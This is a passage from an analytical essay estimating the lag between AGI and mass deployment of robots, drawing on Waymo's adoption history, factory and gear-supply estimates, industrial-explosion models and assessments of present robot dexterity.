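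In May, Waymo stopped its freeway rides and recalled its software. It later told federal regulators that its cars had driven into closed freeway work zones more than a dozen times. It began to bring the rides back at the end of July. On 5 November, three cars entered another closed section, south of San Francisco, and the next day one tried to pass police who were holding back traffic. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that California's vehicle regulator decided the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" and barred them from freeways. Waymo then halted driverless freeway rides in all five areas where it offered them, though it still runs on ordinary streets. The regulator wants proof that the cars can handle work zones and emergency vehicles reliably, and has set no date for a decision.

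### Where the 39 years went

Most of the 39 years since the Munich demonstration were spent getting cars to drive well enough on their own. For the first 36 years, until 2023, no company could carry passengers in large numbers without a driver. In the Cotra and Lee debate, Cotra says thinking was a bigger obstacle for self-driving cars than hardware. If so, AGI might greatly shorten this stage.

Some of the delay in developing skills came from hardware, though. In *Deployment at scale takes decades*, Brooks describes a method that lets a robot map its surroundings while keeping track of its own position. He and two researchers in Toulouse independently came up with its central idea in 1985. Hundreds of people then worked on it for 20 years, but it took about 30 years to start becoming practical, and large-scale use depended on cheap graphics chips. Many AI researchers working together could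 probably have done the mathematics much faster, but they would still have had to wait for the chips. Robot developers after AGI would already have those chips, because AGI will run on similar ones.

The years since 2023 are a better guide to what happens once a machine has most of the skill it needs. Waymo had 1,500 cars in May 2025 and about 4,000 in the late summer of 2026, so its fleet was doubling about once a year. At that rate, it would pass a million cars in 2034, 11 years after the service reached 10,000 rides a week. A million cars is less than half a percent of the cars in the United States. Even without the years spent developing the skill, the case suggests a wait of about a decade for one kind of machine in one country, with human engineers doing the work.

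A shortage of cars doesn't seem to explain all of that wait. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, Waymo's mileage in California rose 18% while its rides fell 3%, and its cars drove nearly half of their miles without a passenger. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have outgrown demand, that cars may have been preparing for new areas, or that the freeway pause may have left them badly distributed. If the fleet did outgrow demand, building cars faster would have achieved little.

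Cost is another obstacle. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter on revenue of $372 million, although some of the loss comes from other businesses. Waymo raised $16 billion from investors in February and borrowed $5 billion in October. General Motors suspended its rival service, Cruise, in late 2023, after one of the cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had just hit and the company was not entirely open about its safety problems. It closed the business a year later.

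Regulation adds a delay that intelligence can't easily remove, because evidence about rare accidents takes time to gather. Human drivers have about 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles on the streets Waymo uses. If a new car were exactly as dangerous as a human driver, the chance of it covering *m* million miles without such a crash would be

e<sup>−0.21*m*</sup>,

which falls to 5% at about 14 million miles. A company that wanted to show at this standard that its car was safer would therefore need 14 million miles without a serious crash. At 170 miles a day per car, roughly what Waymo's cars in California manage, a fleet of 4,000 would need three weeks, but a trial fleet of 100 would need more than two years. The maker of a new household robot would start with the small fleet. AGI could help by building simulations good enough to replace some of the testing, if regulators accepted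 them.

### Slower and faster machines

Starship's delivery robots, which Lee once expected to see everywhere, show that a machine can spread slowly even when it works. They are small wheeled robots that deliver food at four miles an hour, and Lee doesn't think they needed any major breakthrough, at least in hardware. He isn't sure exactly why the company hasn't grown faster, but guesses that engineers had to make the robots more reliable and easier to repair, that people had to maintain them, and that the margins were thin. A robot that saves a few minutes of cheap labour per trip earns too little to cover much maintenance, so a robot that did a full day's manual work could cover higher maintenance costs.

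Industrial robot arms have been on sale for decades, and yearly production has taken about eight years to double. The International Federation of Robotics' forecast for 2029 implies slightly slower growth. But these arms have narrow skills and high set-up costs, so their growth is weak evidence of how fast a robot that could learn a new job from spoken instructions would spread.

Electric cars spread at very different speeds in different countries. They made up about 8% of new cars sold in the United States in 2025, but 89% in Norway in 2024. Brooks attributes Norway's lead largely to its taxes on buying petrol cars. A government can evidently speed up the adoption of a working product by many years.

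Use of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket grew quickly, which Brooks admits he didn't foresee. The rocket had flown 46 times by the start of 2018 and 582 times eight years later, so the total grew by about 38% a year. SpaceX was its own customer for about half of the launches, mostly to put up its Starlink satellites, and didn't have to wait for other buyers. A robot maker could likewise put its first machines to work in its own factories. But each booster flies many times, so launches could grow much faster than the number of rockets built.

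The time needed to reach 100 million robots varies widely across these growth rates. For each rate, the table starts from either 5 million robots, the present number of industrial robots in use, or 10,000, which is closer to the number of full-size humanoids.

| Growth rate taken from | Growth a year | Years from 5 million to 100 million | Years from 10,000 to 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production of industrial robots | 9% | 35 | 106 |
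| Falcon 9 launches | 38% | 9 | 29 |
| Waymo's rides in California | 50% | 7 | 23 |
| Waymo's fleet | 100% | 4 | 13 |

The last column probably overstates the wait, because products often grow fastest when they are new, as Waymo's rides did. But a forecaster who expects 100 million robots within five years of AGI must assume either several million useful robots at the start or much faster growth than any in the table.

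### Is this time different?

A reader suggested to Brooks that such cycles are getting shorter, so a change that once took 20 to 50 years might now take 10. Brooks replied that this is the "this time is different" mistake, which people made in every one of his examples, and that the only reason to believe it is a wish to live at a special moment. That is a fair answer to someone who just feels that everything is speeding up, but it works poorly against the case for a short lag. That case relies on AGI making engineering labor plentiful, and trained engineers were scarce in all of Brooks's examples.

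A robot that could do most manual jobs would also have buyers in nearly every industry, whereas containers made shipping cheaper and Waymo's cars replace drivers. If the robot cost less than a worker's wages, companies that waited to buy it would soon face competitors with lower labor costs.

Brooks also chose his examples with hindsight. They include technologies that took a long time and eventually succeeded, and he leaves out some that spread quickly. One of these is Android, which is built on Linux, one of his own examples. The first Android phone went on sale in 2008, and people were using more than 2 billion Android devices by 2017. Phones had advantages that robots won't, since most buyers were replacing an older phone, large electronics factories already existed, and a faulty phone rarely hurts anyone. But Android shows that hardware doesn't always take "longer than 20 years" to spread.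 The choice of starting date matters just as much. Self-driving cars have taken 39 years counted from the Munich demonstration, 19 from the DARPA contest, and three from when they reached 10,000 rides a week.

AGI should greatly shorten some of these delays. The staff who advise stuck Waymo cars work on computers, so AGI could by definition replace them, and it could answer thousands of cars at once during a power cut. It could also do much of the work that slows companies' adoption of new systems, such as rewriting old software, redesigning a warehouse around robots and training staff.

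AGI would help much less with work that has to happen in the world. People would still have to close car doors, at least until another robot could do it. Robot joints would still need endurance tests, and new fleets would need time to build a safety record. AGI could write a company's application to a regulator in an afternoon, but voters and officials would decide how much risk to accept. Waymo lost access to California's freeways despite having far fewer injury crashes on ordinary streets than human drivers.

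As a rough judgement, history suggests it would take about 5 to 15 years to go from the first robots that can do most manual jobs to 100 million of them. The wait would be near 5 years only if AGI removed much of the delay. Growth at Waymo's present rate from a small start would take close to 15 years. Like Lee's 10 to 20 years, this range isn't counted from AGI.

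## Estimates from factories and supply chains

The 5 to 15 years suggested by adoption history includes the time it takes to win over buyers. If robots were cheap and capable enough to remove that delay, the limit would be how fast factories could build them. Denain and Rivière offer the most detailed estimate of that limit. They suppose capable robots set off a demand shock, a sudden and very large rise in orders, and estimate how many robots the world could be making about three years later.

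### Production before any shock

They start from output in 2025 and the trend since 2022.

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Time for yearly output to double |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robot arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots | 33 million | 3.5 years |

If the humanoid trend continued, the world would have about 75 million humanoids in 2031, which is close to mass deployment without any shock. Denain and Rivière think the trend is probably an anomaly. It starts from a few hundred machines, and most buyers want a humanoid for research or publicity. They put more trust in the trend for quadrupeds, which customers use to inspect and guard sites. Chinese manufacturers have undercut the American firm Boston Dynamics by over 90%, and a basic quadruped now costs about $1,600.

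Humanoid output has kept growing almost as fast in 2026. The research firm Counterpoint counted more than 22,000 shipped in the first half of the year, according to Yicai's *机构：2026年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近300%* (2026). Counterpoint expects more than 50,000 for the whole year, 210% more than in 2025, which means shipments double about every seven months. Another firm, IDC, counted nearly 25,000 for the same half-year, as Koetsier reports in *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (2026). *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) cites a Chinese industry body's count of over 40,000 from China alone. The three probably define humanoids differently, but at this rate of growth a twofold disagreement about output shifts the dates by only about seven months.

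Counterpoint also expects the main demand for humanoids to shift over the next five years from performances, education and data collection to services and industry. This implies that most customers who would use humanoids for productive work have not bought any yet.

### Wartime precedents

Denain and Rivière estimate how much a shock would speed up production by comparing yearly growth before and after past emergencies. American fighter production, for example, grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War mobilisation and 2.8-fold a year afterwards, so the shock multiplied the growth factor by 2.2.

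| Case | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | After ÷ before |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25-fold | 2.8-fold | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57-fold | 4.47-fold | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32-fold | 1.91-fold | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | none | 4.65-fold | 4.7 |
| First-person-view drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11-fold | 1.32-fold | 1.2 |
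| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | none | 1.7-fold | 1.7 |

They take 1.4 to 2.2 as the range for the most comparable cases and apply it to a shock at the end of 2027. By then, they assume, humanoid output will be doubling every nine months and will have reached about 200,000 a year. Counterpoint's forecast fits this well, since 50,000 in 2026 would grow fourfold in the 18 months from the middle of that year. A nine-month doubling time means 2.5-fold growth a year, which the shock would raise to between 3.5-fold and 5.5-fold. After three years, yearly output would be between

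200,000 × 3.5³ ≈ 9 million and 200,000 × 5.5³ ≈ 33 million,

or roughly 10 to 30 million.

No wartime industry in the table grew 5.5-fold a year, the top of this range, and the fastest, synthetic rubber, started from almost nothing and still took four years to build. The method multiplies a wartime speed-up by a growth rate that was already exceptional, and an industry that is doubling every nine months may have less room to accelerate than one that was barely growing. Governments in the 1940s could also order car makers to build tanks. But a machine that replaced manual workers would be worth far more to its buyers than any product in the table, so manufacturers would have more money to spend on removing obstacles.

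### Factories and gears

Denain and Rivière also look at what a manufacturer would need, because the precedents don't identify what would hold robots back. The first requirement is an equipped factory. Tesla's car plant in Shanghai began trial production 8 months after construction started. With unlimited funding, a robot factory in China might take 6 to 9 months, though 10 to 12 is more usual. In most Western countries it would take two years or more. Western companies could save time by converting car plants. Ford took 8 to 10 months to convert a plant in Louisville to electric vehicles.

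The number of factories needed to make 10 million humanoids a year looks manageable. Agility Robotics has a 70,000-square-foot plant that makes 150 to 500 humanoids a year and is meant to reach 10,000. If it reaches 60% of that target, it will make about 0.09 robots per square foot a year, nearly the same as the 0.1 cars per square foot of a car factory. At that density, 10 million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet, or about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. About 40,000 people could build the plants and 40,000 to 120,000 could run them. These numbers are small compared with the existing car industry, but they rely on Agility's target, and its plant now makes at most a twelfth of the output the estimate assumes.

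Parts are a tighter limit. The world already makes enough cameras, bearings, batteries and wiring for a very large increase in robot production. The scarcest parts are reducers, the precision gears between a robot's motors and its joints. A motor spins fast with little force, and the reducer trades that speed for torque so that a small motor can lift a heavy limb. A humanoid typically has 20 to 40 of them. Manufacturers make about 3 million planetary reducers a year, the type used in heavily loaded joints such as the thighs, and the robot design in the estimate needs six:

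3,000,000 ÷ 6 = 500,000 humanoids a year

Another type, common in elbows, also limits output to 500,000 humanoids a year, because 2 million are made a year and each robot needs four. That is about 30 times the humanoid output of 2025. The next lowest limits are about 1 million humanoids a year for the compact gears in wrists, and 1.25 million for torque sensors and for the encoders that measure a joint's position. All these figures assume that robot makers could buy the whole world supply, which they couldn't, because other industries use the same parts.

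The calculation is for a fairly simple robot without dexterous hands. Tesla's current Optimus has roughly 50 actuators in each hand, and if most manufacturers did the same, each robot could need at least three times as many reducers. The better hands that Brooks says robots need could therefore make it harder to build them in the large numbers that short-lag forecasters call for. Denain and Rivière think much of the early demand will come from warehouses and light manufacturing, which don't need full dexterity.

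Reducer output can also grow. The gears need tolerances of micrometres, but factories can make them without the clean rooms that chips require. Chinese suppliers are investing heavily and accepting low margins, and they work close to the companies that assemble the robots. Current expansion plans would roughly double reducer output by 2028 and quadruple it by 2030. A 10- to 30-fold rise looks plausible if demand suddenly surges.

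### Output at the end of 2030

If the shock came at the end of 2027, manufacturers would spend much of 2028 building factories, which would leave about two years of production at full speed before the end of 2030. The table gives the production rates that Denain and Rivière think the world could reach by then.

| Type of robot | Clearly achievable, a year | Plausible, a year | At or beyond the upper end, a year |
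|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | Over 15 million |
| Quadrupeds | 2–5 million | 8–15 million | 20 million |
| Drones | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion |

The lowest range for humanoids is cautious because it only requires reducer makers to carry out the expansion they already plan. The middle range requires them to expand much faster and several waves of factories to open on time. Drone production can grow sooner because it doesn't need purpose-built plants. Ukraine's drone makers started in small workshops, and their output of first-person-view drones passed 2 million a year.

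These numbers are for an expansion that people run and that starts once capable robots exist, so an estimate of the lag from AGI has to add the time until such robots exist and account for AGI's help. They also leave out robots building robots, which Denain and Rivière think would matter only after the first few waves of production, because a few thousand robots add little to a workforce of millions. Up to 2030, the main omission is therefore AI management, which could affect the first factory as much as later ones.

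### Converting the car industry

Todd reaches a far higher number by asking what the world's car factories could make instead. They produce about 90 million cars a year, and a typical car weighs 1,500 kilograms. If a humanoid weighs 80 kilograms and the factories are half as efficient at making robots, by weight, as at making cars, they could make

90 million × 1,500 × 0.5 ÷ 80 ≈ 840 million robots a year.

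He rounds this to a billion and thinks it could happen in under five years, given enough demand. He expects the demand because costs tend to fall as production grows. Each doubling of solar panel production has cut costs by about 20%. At that rate, ten doublings would cut the cost of a humanoid from $100,000 to about $10,000. If it worked around the clock for three years, the hardware would cost 40 cents an hour. Maintenance might double that, and the AI controlling it could at first cost $10 an hour, but he expects software costs to become negligible within six years.

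Weight is a poor measure of how hard something is to make, though. Much of a car is pressed steel, while a humanoid is mostly joints. If each humanoid uses six planetary reducers, making a billion humanoids a year would take 6 billion of these gears, 2,000 times present output. A 30-fold increase looks possible by the end of 2030, but output would still have to grow another 67-fold after that.

If a humanoid needs about as much factory space to build as a car, as the Agility plant is supposed to show, converting every car factory in the world would yield about 80 million humanoids a year, a tenth of Todd's figure. At that rate, building 100 million robots would take 15 months. With only half the factories converted, it would take two and a half years, plus the time needed to refit them. So even if Todd's figure is 10 or 20 times too high, assembly plants are unlikely to make the lag long,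 though the supply of parts might.

Todd presents his figures as order-of-magnitude estimates and asks readers who know manufacturing to correct them. In his slower case, car factories can't make robots, and going from 10,000 robots a year to a billion would take 17 years even if output doubled every year. He guesses that superintelligence could make expansion 2 to 10 times faster than history suggests, which would shorten the 17 years to between two and nine.

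Daniel Kokotajlo replied to Todd with two faster guesses, which he called wild. He thought that in a world without superintelligence, where humanoids were seen as the key to winning a war, output might grow tenfold a year and reach a billion in five years. Todd answered that even wartime production hadn't quite grown that fast for that long. The table of precedents supports Todd, since its fastest case is less than fivefold growth.

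Kokotajlo expected output to reach a billion humanoids a year within about one year, assuming superintelligence was in charge at every level and governments waived the rules. He imagined the AI studying records from companies such as Tesla and Boston Dynamics and planning in a week how to refit existing factories. Carrying out the plan would take six months and bring output to a million a year. His main argument is that SpaceX seems to work about five times faster than Blue Origin under the same physical constraints, so a superintelligence should be able to beat SpaceX by at least as much. That is a fair reason to expect a much faster expansion than people could manage. But output would have to rise another thousandfold in the second six months, and a fivefold or even 25-fold advantage in speed doesn't explain how the suppliers of gears and motors would keep up. His estimate also starts from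 superintelligence, so a lag counted from AGI would have to include the time it takes to get from AGI to superintelligence.

### How fast could robots copy themselves?

Once robots can do all the work in mines, power stations and factories, they can make more of everything they need, including more robots. Forethought calls the resulting growth an industrial explosion and expects it to follow a stage in which AI directs human workers. The most recent doubling of the world's robot stock took six years. Forethought uses two methods to estimate that the first doublings would take about a year each with today's machines and plentiful AI to control them.

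One derivation compares what factories produce with what they cost. American manufacturers added about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. (Forethought prints billions, and its summary table has the ratio upside down, but the worked figures use it correctly.) If all that value took the form of new factories and equipment, the stock would double in

5.4 ÷ 2.6 ≈ 2.1 years.

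Wages make up roughly half the cost of new equipment, and robots would have to replace the workers who earn them. Forethought expects running factories day and night to more than make up for this. It then assumes that very capable AI management would make factories two to four times as productive, which brings the doubling time to a year or less.

The weakness of this method is that "manufacturing" includes goods such as biscuits and medicines, which can't substitute for machine tools, and excludes the mines, power stations and roads that manufacturers rely on. The final step is also a guess about AI, and without it the estimate stays at about two years.

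The other derivation is based on how long a robot would take to pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times the hours at twice the average pace would earn $240,000 a year, so at a price of $100,000 it would pay for itself in five months. Forethought thinks that is too fast, because the price assumes that existing factories spread their costs over many years. Suppose a factory's cost is normally spread over ten years, but the number of robots must double in two. The factory cost per robot would then be five times higher. Even if the whole $100,000 were factory cost, the robot would cost $500,000 and earn $480,000 in two years, so a doubling time of about two years would still be plausible. Forethought's final estimate is a doubling time of one to two years, falling to about one year once cheap AI has replaced the engineers and managers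 whose pay is part of the price.

Payback time depends on wages, which have little to do with how fast machines can make machines. In a country where workers earn $4,000 a year, the same robot would take more than four years to pay for itself, even though it would be no harder to make. As robots became common, the wages they competed with would probably fall too. The calculation is good evidence that investors would badly want robots, but much weaker evidence of how quickly they could get them. Forethought gives this method less weight than the other and describes the whole paper as a rough note. The paper's appendix ends with an initial doubling time of "a few years", which fits the two derivations better than the one year in the main text.

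If robots became cheaper to make as their numbers grew, later doublings would be faster. Forethought expects the growth rate to double after every one to five doublings of the robot stock. If the first doubling took one year and the growth rate doubled after every three doublings, the stock would grow from 10 million robots to a billion in about 4.7 years, compared with 6.6 at a constant rate.

### Following the whole supply chain

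Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, avoids the problem with the biscuits in *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 1* (2026), the first post in a series on the forum LessWrong. He uses US government tables that record what each of 398 industries buys from the others, what equipment each industry holds and how fast that equipment wears out. From these he calculates the fastest an economy could grow if it reinvested everything it made and machines did all the work. With free labour and factories running as they do today, this growth rate, *g*, is 0.61 a year, so the economy doubles in ln 2/*g*, or 1.1 years.

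The table shows the doubling time in years as he adds the costs he had left out, first for wartime-style operation with normal stops for maintenance, and then for the theoretical maximum, with every plant running every hour of the week.

| Costs included | Wartime-style operation | Every hour of the week |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Robots at $30,000 each, and computing | 0.9 | 0.6 |
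| More expensive mining and energy | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Construction delays | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| People consuming part of the output | 2.2 | 1.2 |

Consumption affects the doubling time most, while robots affect it surprisingly little because they account for only 1.4% of this economy's output. Even if robots and computing both cost ten times as much, the economy would double in about two years with factories running as they do today. Results are similar for most other rich countries, although Germany's doubling time with free labour is 1.8 years.

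Binder's agreement with Forethought is weaker confirmation than it seems, because Forethought credits Binder and a colleague with suggesting its comparison of output and capital. Binder's method is much more thorough, but the two are not independent, since both infer the speed of growth from the value of existing capital.

A one-year doubling time also applies to an economy already reorganized around steel, machinery and construction, and today's economy makes far too few machine tools for that. *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 2* (2026), also by Binder, models the transition in the United States, with people's consumption held at its present level. Electricity grows more slowly than the other important sectors. With factories on a wartime footing, its output takes 2.4 years to double, or about four years with construction delays. The number of robots passes 20 million around year 4 and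 reaches the hundreds of millions by year 8. If the stock doubles about once a year, as it eventually does in the model, it passes 100 million a little after year 6.

That last figure is an inference, and it counts from the moment machines can replace all human labour. Binder (2026) argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that this moment would come soon after AGI, because AGI could learn to operate machines. If he is right, the lag would be six or seven years for the United States alone, and less for the world if other countries built robots at the same time. If robots first needed several years of work on skills and hardware, the same model would be consistent with a lag of ten years or more.

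Part 2 compares its robot numbers with Epoch AI's and finds them broadly similar, but the match is with Epoch AI's optimistic range of 5 to 15 million humanoids a year, which is for the whole world. In Binder's model, making robots is easy compared with producing energy and raw materials, while for Denain and Rivière reducers are the main limit. Much of this difference comes from the level of detail. Binder's model has 71 sectors, so it can't show a shortage of one type of gear within a sector as large as machinery. The parts list is the better guide for the first few years, when the industry is small and a single part can stop an assembly line. Binder's model becomes more useful later, when there are hundreds of millions of robots and many new power stations to build.

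Binder also finds that dismantling existing buildings and machines for reuse would bring forward the doubling of electricity output by a few months at most. Most of the useful equipment is already being used to make things people need, and most of the surplus is housing, which is little use for building factories. This counts only partly against Todd, because a car plant could start making robots without adding to the electricity supply.

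### Materials, power and chips

Some readers of Forethought's paper objected that factories need energy and raw materials, whose prices would soar as soon as robots began to multiply. This is a serious objection to an economy that doubles every year for a decade, but a much weaker one to building 100 million humanoids. At 80 kilograms each, they would weigh 8 million tonnes, about 6% of the weight of the cars made in a year, and even a billion would weigh less than those cars.

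Batteries would become a constraint at a billion robots. If each robot carried a 2-kilowatt-hour battery, they would need 2 billion kilowatt-hours, equal to the world's entire battery output for a year. Spread over several years, that would be demanding but possible. Todd assumes each robot would draw 0.3 kilowatts, and Part 1 assumes about 1 kilowatt. At those rates, 100 million robots working around the clock would use 1% to 3% of the world's present electricity, and a billion would use 8% to 28%, not counting the data centres that control them.

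Part 1 considers how growth of the whole economy would affect the supply of each metal. Iron, aluminium and manganese are plentiful. Copper is harder to supply because miners have already used the best deposits, and the average ore grade has fallen from about 2% copper in 1900 to 0.5% today. In an economy ten times the present size, it would fall to about 0.15%. Below 0.1%, copper atoms are held in ordinary rock, and the energy needed to extract them rises by an estimated factor of 100 to 1,000. Manufacturers could replace much of the copper with aluminium, though the parts would be somewhat larger. Supply is tightest for dysprosium, which keeps the strongest magnets working at high temperatures. To get enough of it, miners would have to process 50 to 100 times its mass in other rare earths, and the alternative magnets store about a tenth of the energy.

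Oil would run short sooner, because building enough factories and equipment to quadruple the economy would largely exhaust the reserves. An economy that switched to solar or nuclear power would grow more slowly, and Binder puts its doubling time closer to two years than one. A reader of Forethought noted that a solar panel takes time to produce the energy needed to make another, on the order of a year with present technology. An economy powered by such panels would double more slowly than that, because it also needs energy for everything else it builds.

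Chips may be the hardest constraint to rule out. Part 1 assumes that controlling a robot takes about as much computing power as a human brain provides, and that an eight-chip server supplies 30 times that amount for $425,000, including its share of the data centre. A hundred million robots working around the clock would then need over 3 million servers, costing about $1.4 trillion, compared with $3 trillion for the robots' bodies. Plausible estimates of the brain's computing power span four orders of magnitude, so the true cost could be trivial or prohibitive. When a reader of Part 1 suggested that advanced chips would be the main bottleneck, Binder replied that they are a small share of the capital required, but added that he hadn't looked into it in detail and that a larger sector in his data might be hiding the problem. The AI doing all office work would also need those chips, leaving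 fewer for robots.

None of these materials seems likely to stop the first 100 million robots, though chips or gears could delay them. Material limits matter more for a billion robots, and more still for an economy that keeps doubling.

### From yearly output to a robot workforce

Denain and Rivière stop at the end of 2030 and estimate yearly output, while the lag depends on the number of robots in use. The following calculation extends their figures, but it isn't theirs. It starts from 3 million humanoids a year at the end of 2030, the top of the range they consider clearly achievable, and lets output double every *T* years. After *t* more years, factories will have made

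*N* = (3 million × *T* / ln 2) × (2<sup>*t*/*T*</sup> − 1)

robots. The doubling times of one and two years are close to the range that the estimates of self-copying machines give. The table adds the three years between the shock and the end of 2030.

| Yearly output doubles every | Years from the shock to 100 million | Years from the shock to 1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 7.6 | 11 |
| Two years | 10 | 17 |

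The calculation ignores the few million robots made before the end of 2030, which would make the dates slightly earlier, and scrapped robots, which would make them later. The effect of scrapping is limited because most of the machines in a fast-growing stock are new. If robots lasted five years, about 3% of those made would have worn out by the time the total reached a billion at the faster rate, and about 17% at the slower one.

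Production alone can therefore account for a ten-year lag if mass deployment means a billion humanoids, without assuming that dexterity is hard or customers are reluctant. At 100 million, it may or may not, depending on whether output doubles every year or every two years. If a few million machines are enough, production is no reason to expect a long lag, since the world could have that many about three years after the shock. Cotra's AI population, which relies on millions of bodies, would need little more than that. Factories would also be little obstacle if drones and quadrupeds could do the work.

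All these times, like Lee's 10 to 20 years, start from the first robots that can do most manual jobs. His range is close to the table's times for a billion humanoids, but reaching 100 million would take that long only if production grew more slowly than the table assumes or something other than production caused delays.

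## What present robots can do

Nobody had built a robot that could do most manual jobs by the end of 2026, so part of the lag depends on how far present robots fall short. The broadest assessment is *Where Autonomy Works* by Rivière and Denain (2026), who also wrote Epoch AI's study of robot production. They picked 14 tasks and looked for the best evidence that any robot, whatever its shape, could do each one without human control. They then gave each task one of five grades, based on reliability, speed, cost and how well the robot coped with new surroundings.

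| Grade | What robots have shown | Tasks, as of February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Early research | Only fragments of the task | Assembling IKEA furniture; cooking simple meals |
| Significant limits in the lab | Separate skills, under severe constraints | Connecting cables inside a PC; inserting small objects such as keys; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the rubbish |
| Validated in the lab | Most of the skills, with reasonable reliability | Sorting parcels; folding basic laundry; tidying a bedroom |
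| Pilot deployment | Real use within a limited area | Carrying a person through a large building; delivering food |
| Production deployment | Proven commercial value | Picking varied items in a warehouse; navigating underwater |

Only four of the 14 tasks had left the laboratory, and three of those are forms of navigation. Reaching for a glass takes more precision than crossing a room, where a robot can be 10 centimetres off course without trouble. Warehouse picking is the only handling task in commercial use, because a company can arrange the whole site around the robot.

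The grades are for complete jobs, so they are more useful to a forecaster than a list of demonstrations. For example, Figure's humanoid had loaded a dishwasher, added detergent and started the wash, but no robot had cleaned a whole kitchen after a meal.

### Skills that don't transfer

Rivière and Denain think the main obstacle is transfer, the ability to use a skill on new objects, in new places or for new tasks. Most developers train a robot for one task in one setting and film it there. A robot from Physical Intelligence unlocked a door with a key, but it turned the key to the right angle without looking at the keyhole, which suggests it had learned that particular lock. A Berkeley robot that helps build a shelf can handle only one type of plank, and a person drives in the screws.

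Laundry and tidying are the best exceptions. One Physical Intelligence model folded 50 items it had never encountered, in a home that was also new to it. Another, trained on data from about 104 homes, tidied bedrooms in other homes almost as well as a model trained in the test homes, though it often needed more than one try.

If robots can't transfer skills between jobs, developers have to teach each job separately, which might be affordable. Physical Intelligence collected less than nine hours of recordings for most of the difficult household tasks it attempted. At nine hours each, 10,000 tasks would need 90,000 hours of recordings, or about 45 years of one person's full-time work. A large company could afford to hire enough operators to finish that in a few months. But the robot trained on these recordings often failed, even in a setting close to the one where it had trained. The cost would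 be far higher if every hospital and building site needed its own recordings.

Robots are also slow, typically taking 3 to 10 times as long as a person. Rivière and Denain don't consider this the main barrier, since a robot can work 20 hours a day. But the slowest would do only two hours of human work in that time. Slowness matters much more when a production line or a patient is waiting than when a robot is working in a house while the owner is out.

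### The Humanoid Olympics

Robots can soon demonstrate a skill that recently seemed out of reach, though the demonstration may prove little. Benjie Holson chose the household tasks in his "Humanoid Olympics" because he thought they were too hard for current robots and would force developers to go beyond cameras and simple grippers. Within months, Physical Intelligence completed most of them, including turning a key in a lock and spreading peanut butter. Holson had assumed that both of those tasks needed force sensors, but the company's robots had none. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, he says he "wildly underestimated" what such robots could do.

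The company trained its models on hundreds of teleoperated runs of each task. According to Rivière and Denain, the robots then succeeded about 52% of the time on average and took about five times as long as a person to use the key.

This is evidence against Brooks's argument that robots won't become dexterous by learning from recordings without touch. Robots can evidently do more with vision alone than he or Holson expected. But a robot that fails at half its tasks is still much less dexterous than a working mechanic, and it may need touch to close the gap.

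### Paid work and breakdowns

Robots that do one job for paying customers are much more reliable. DYNA Robotics' machines folded over 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and 99% passed the quality check. In a separate test, one robot ran for 24 hours without help and folded more than 850 napkins, 99.4% of them successfully. Its reported speed was about 60% of a person's, but it averaged only one napkin about every 100 seconds, so either the folds were elaborate or the comparison overstates its relative speed.

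Boston Dynamics' Stretch, a wheeled machine that unloads boxes, costs an estimated $300,000 to $500,000 and appears to work faster than people. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that warehouse robots of this kind succeed more than 99% of the time. Amazon's Vulcan arm handles items as varied as books and bags of sweets at close to human speed and calls a person when it gets stuck. Loki Robotics' cleaning robots have worked eight-hour shifts on campuses and in offices for over six months, but the company says people had to control them remotely in many unusual situations.

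Few of these machines are humanoids, but the battery maker CATL uses humanoids to plug connectors into battery packs and claims 99% reliability at human speed. Google DeepMind announced in November 2026 that, in a proof of concept, a humanoid running its Gemini Robotics 2.5 models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. If that means 96% of parts, and the robot handled one every 30 seconds, it would make a mistake about every 12 minutes. A person would have to stay nearby unless the robot could correct most of its own errors.

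The 96% is also weak evidence about other work. Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* gives Google DeepMind's results for the previous version, Gemini Robotics 2. The same humanoid, with the same hands, unscrewed a light bulb in 92% of attempts but screwed one in only 36% of the time. It tied a rubbish bag in 44% of attempts and used a dustpan in 32%. The models can adapt to a new machine in a few hours, according to The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*. That would help companies that use several types of robot.

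Success rates are even less informative about durability. A robot that breaks down at random, once every 100 hours on average, would need repair about every four days of continuous work, yet it has a 99% chance of getting through a one-hour demonstration and a 79% chance of getting through a 24-hour run. To show with 95% confidence that breakdowns come at least 2,000 hours apart on average, a company would need about 6,000 hours of operation without one. A hundred new robots could log those hours in two and a half days, but that test wouldn't show how a gear behaves after a year of wear. DYNA's three months with customers are better evidence than its 24-hour run, but the share of towels that pass inspection doesn't measure how often the robot needed repair.

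### General models at the controls

The biggest change in 2026 was that general AI models, built mainly for computer work, began to control robots well. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested this in November on a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands (*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, 2026). Each model practiced each of ten tasks five times and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It was then tested on ten new scenes per task, with different rooms, lighting and objects.

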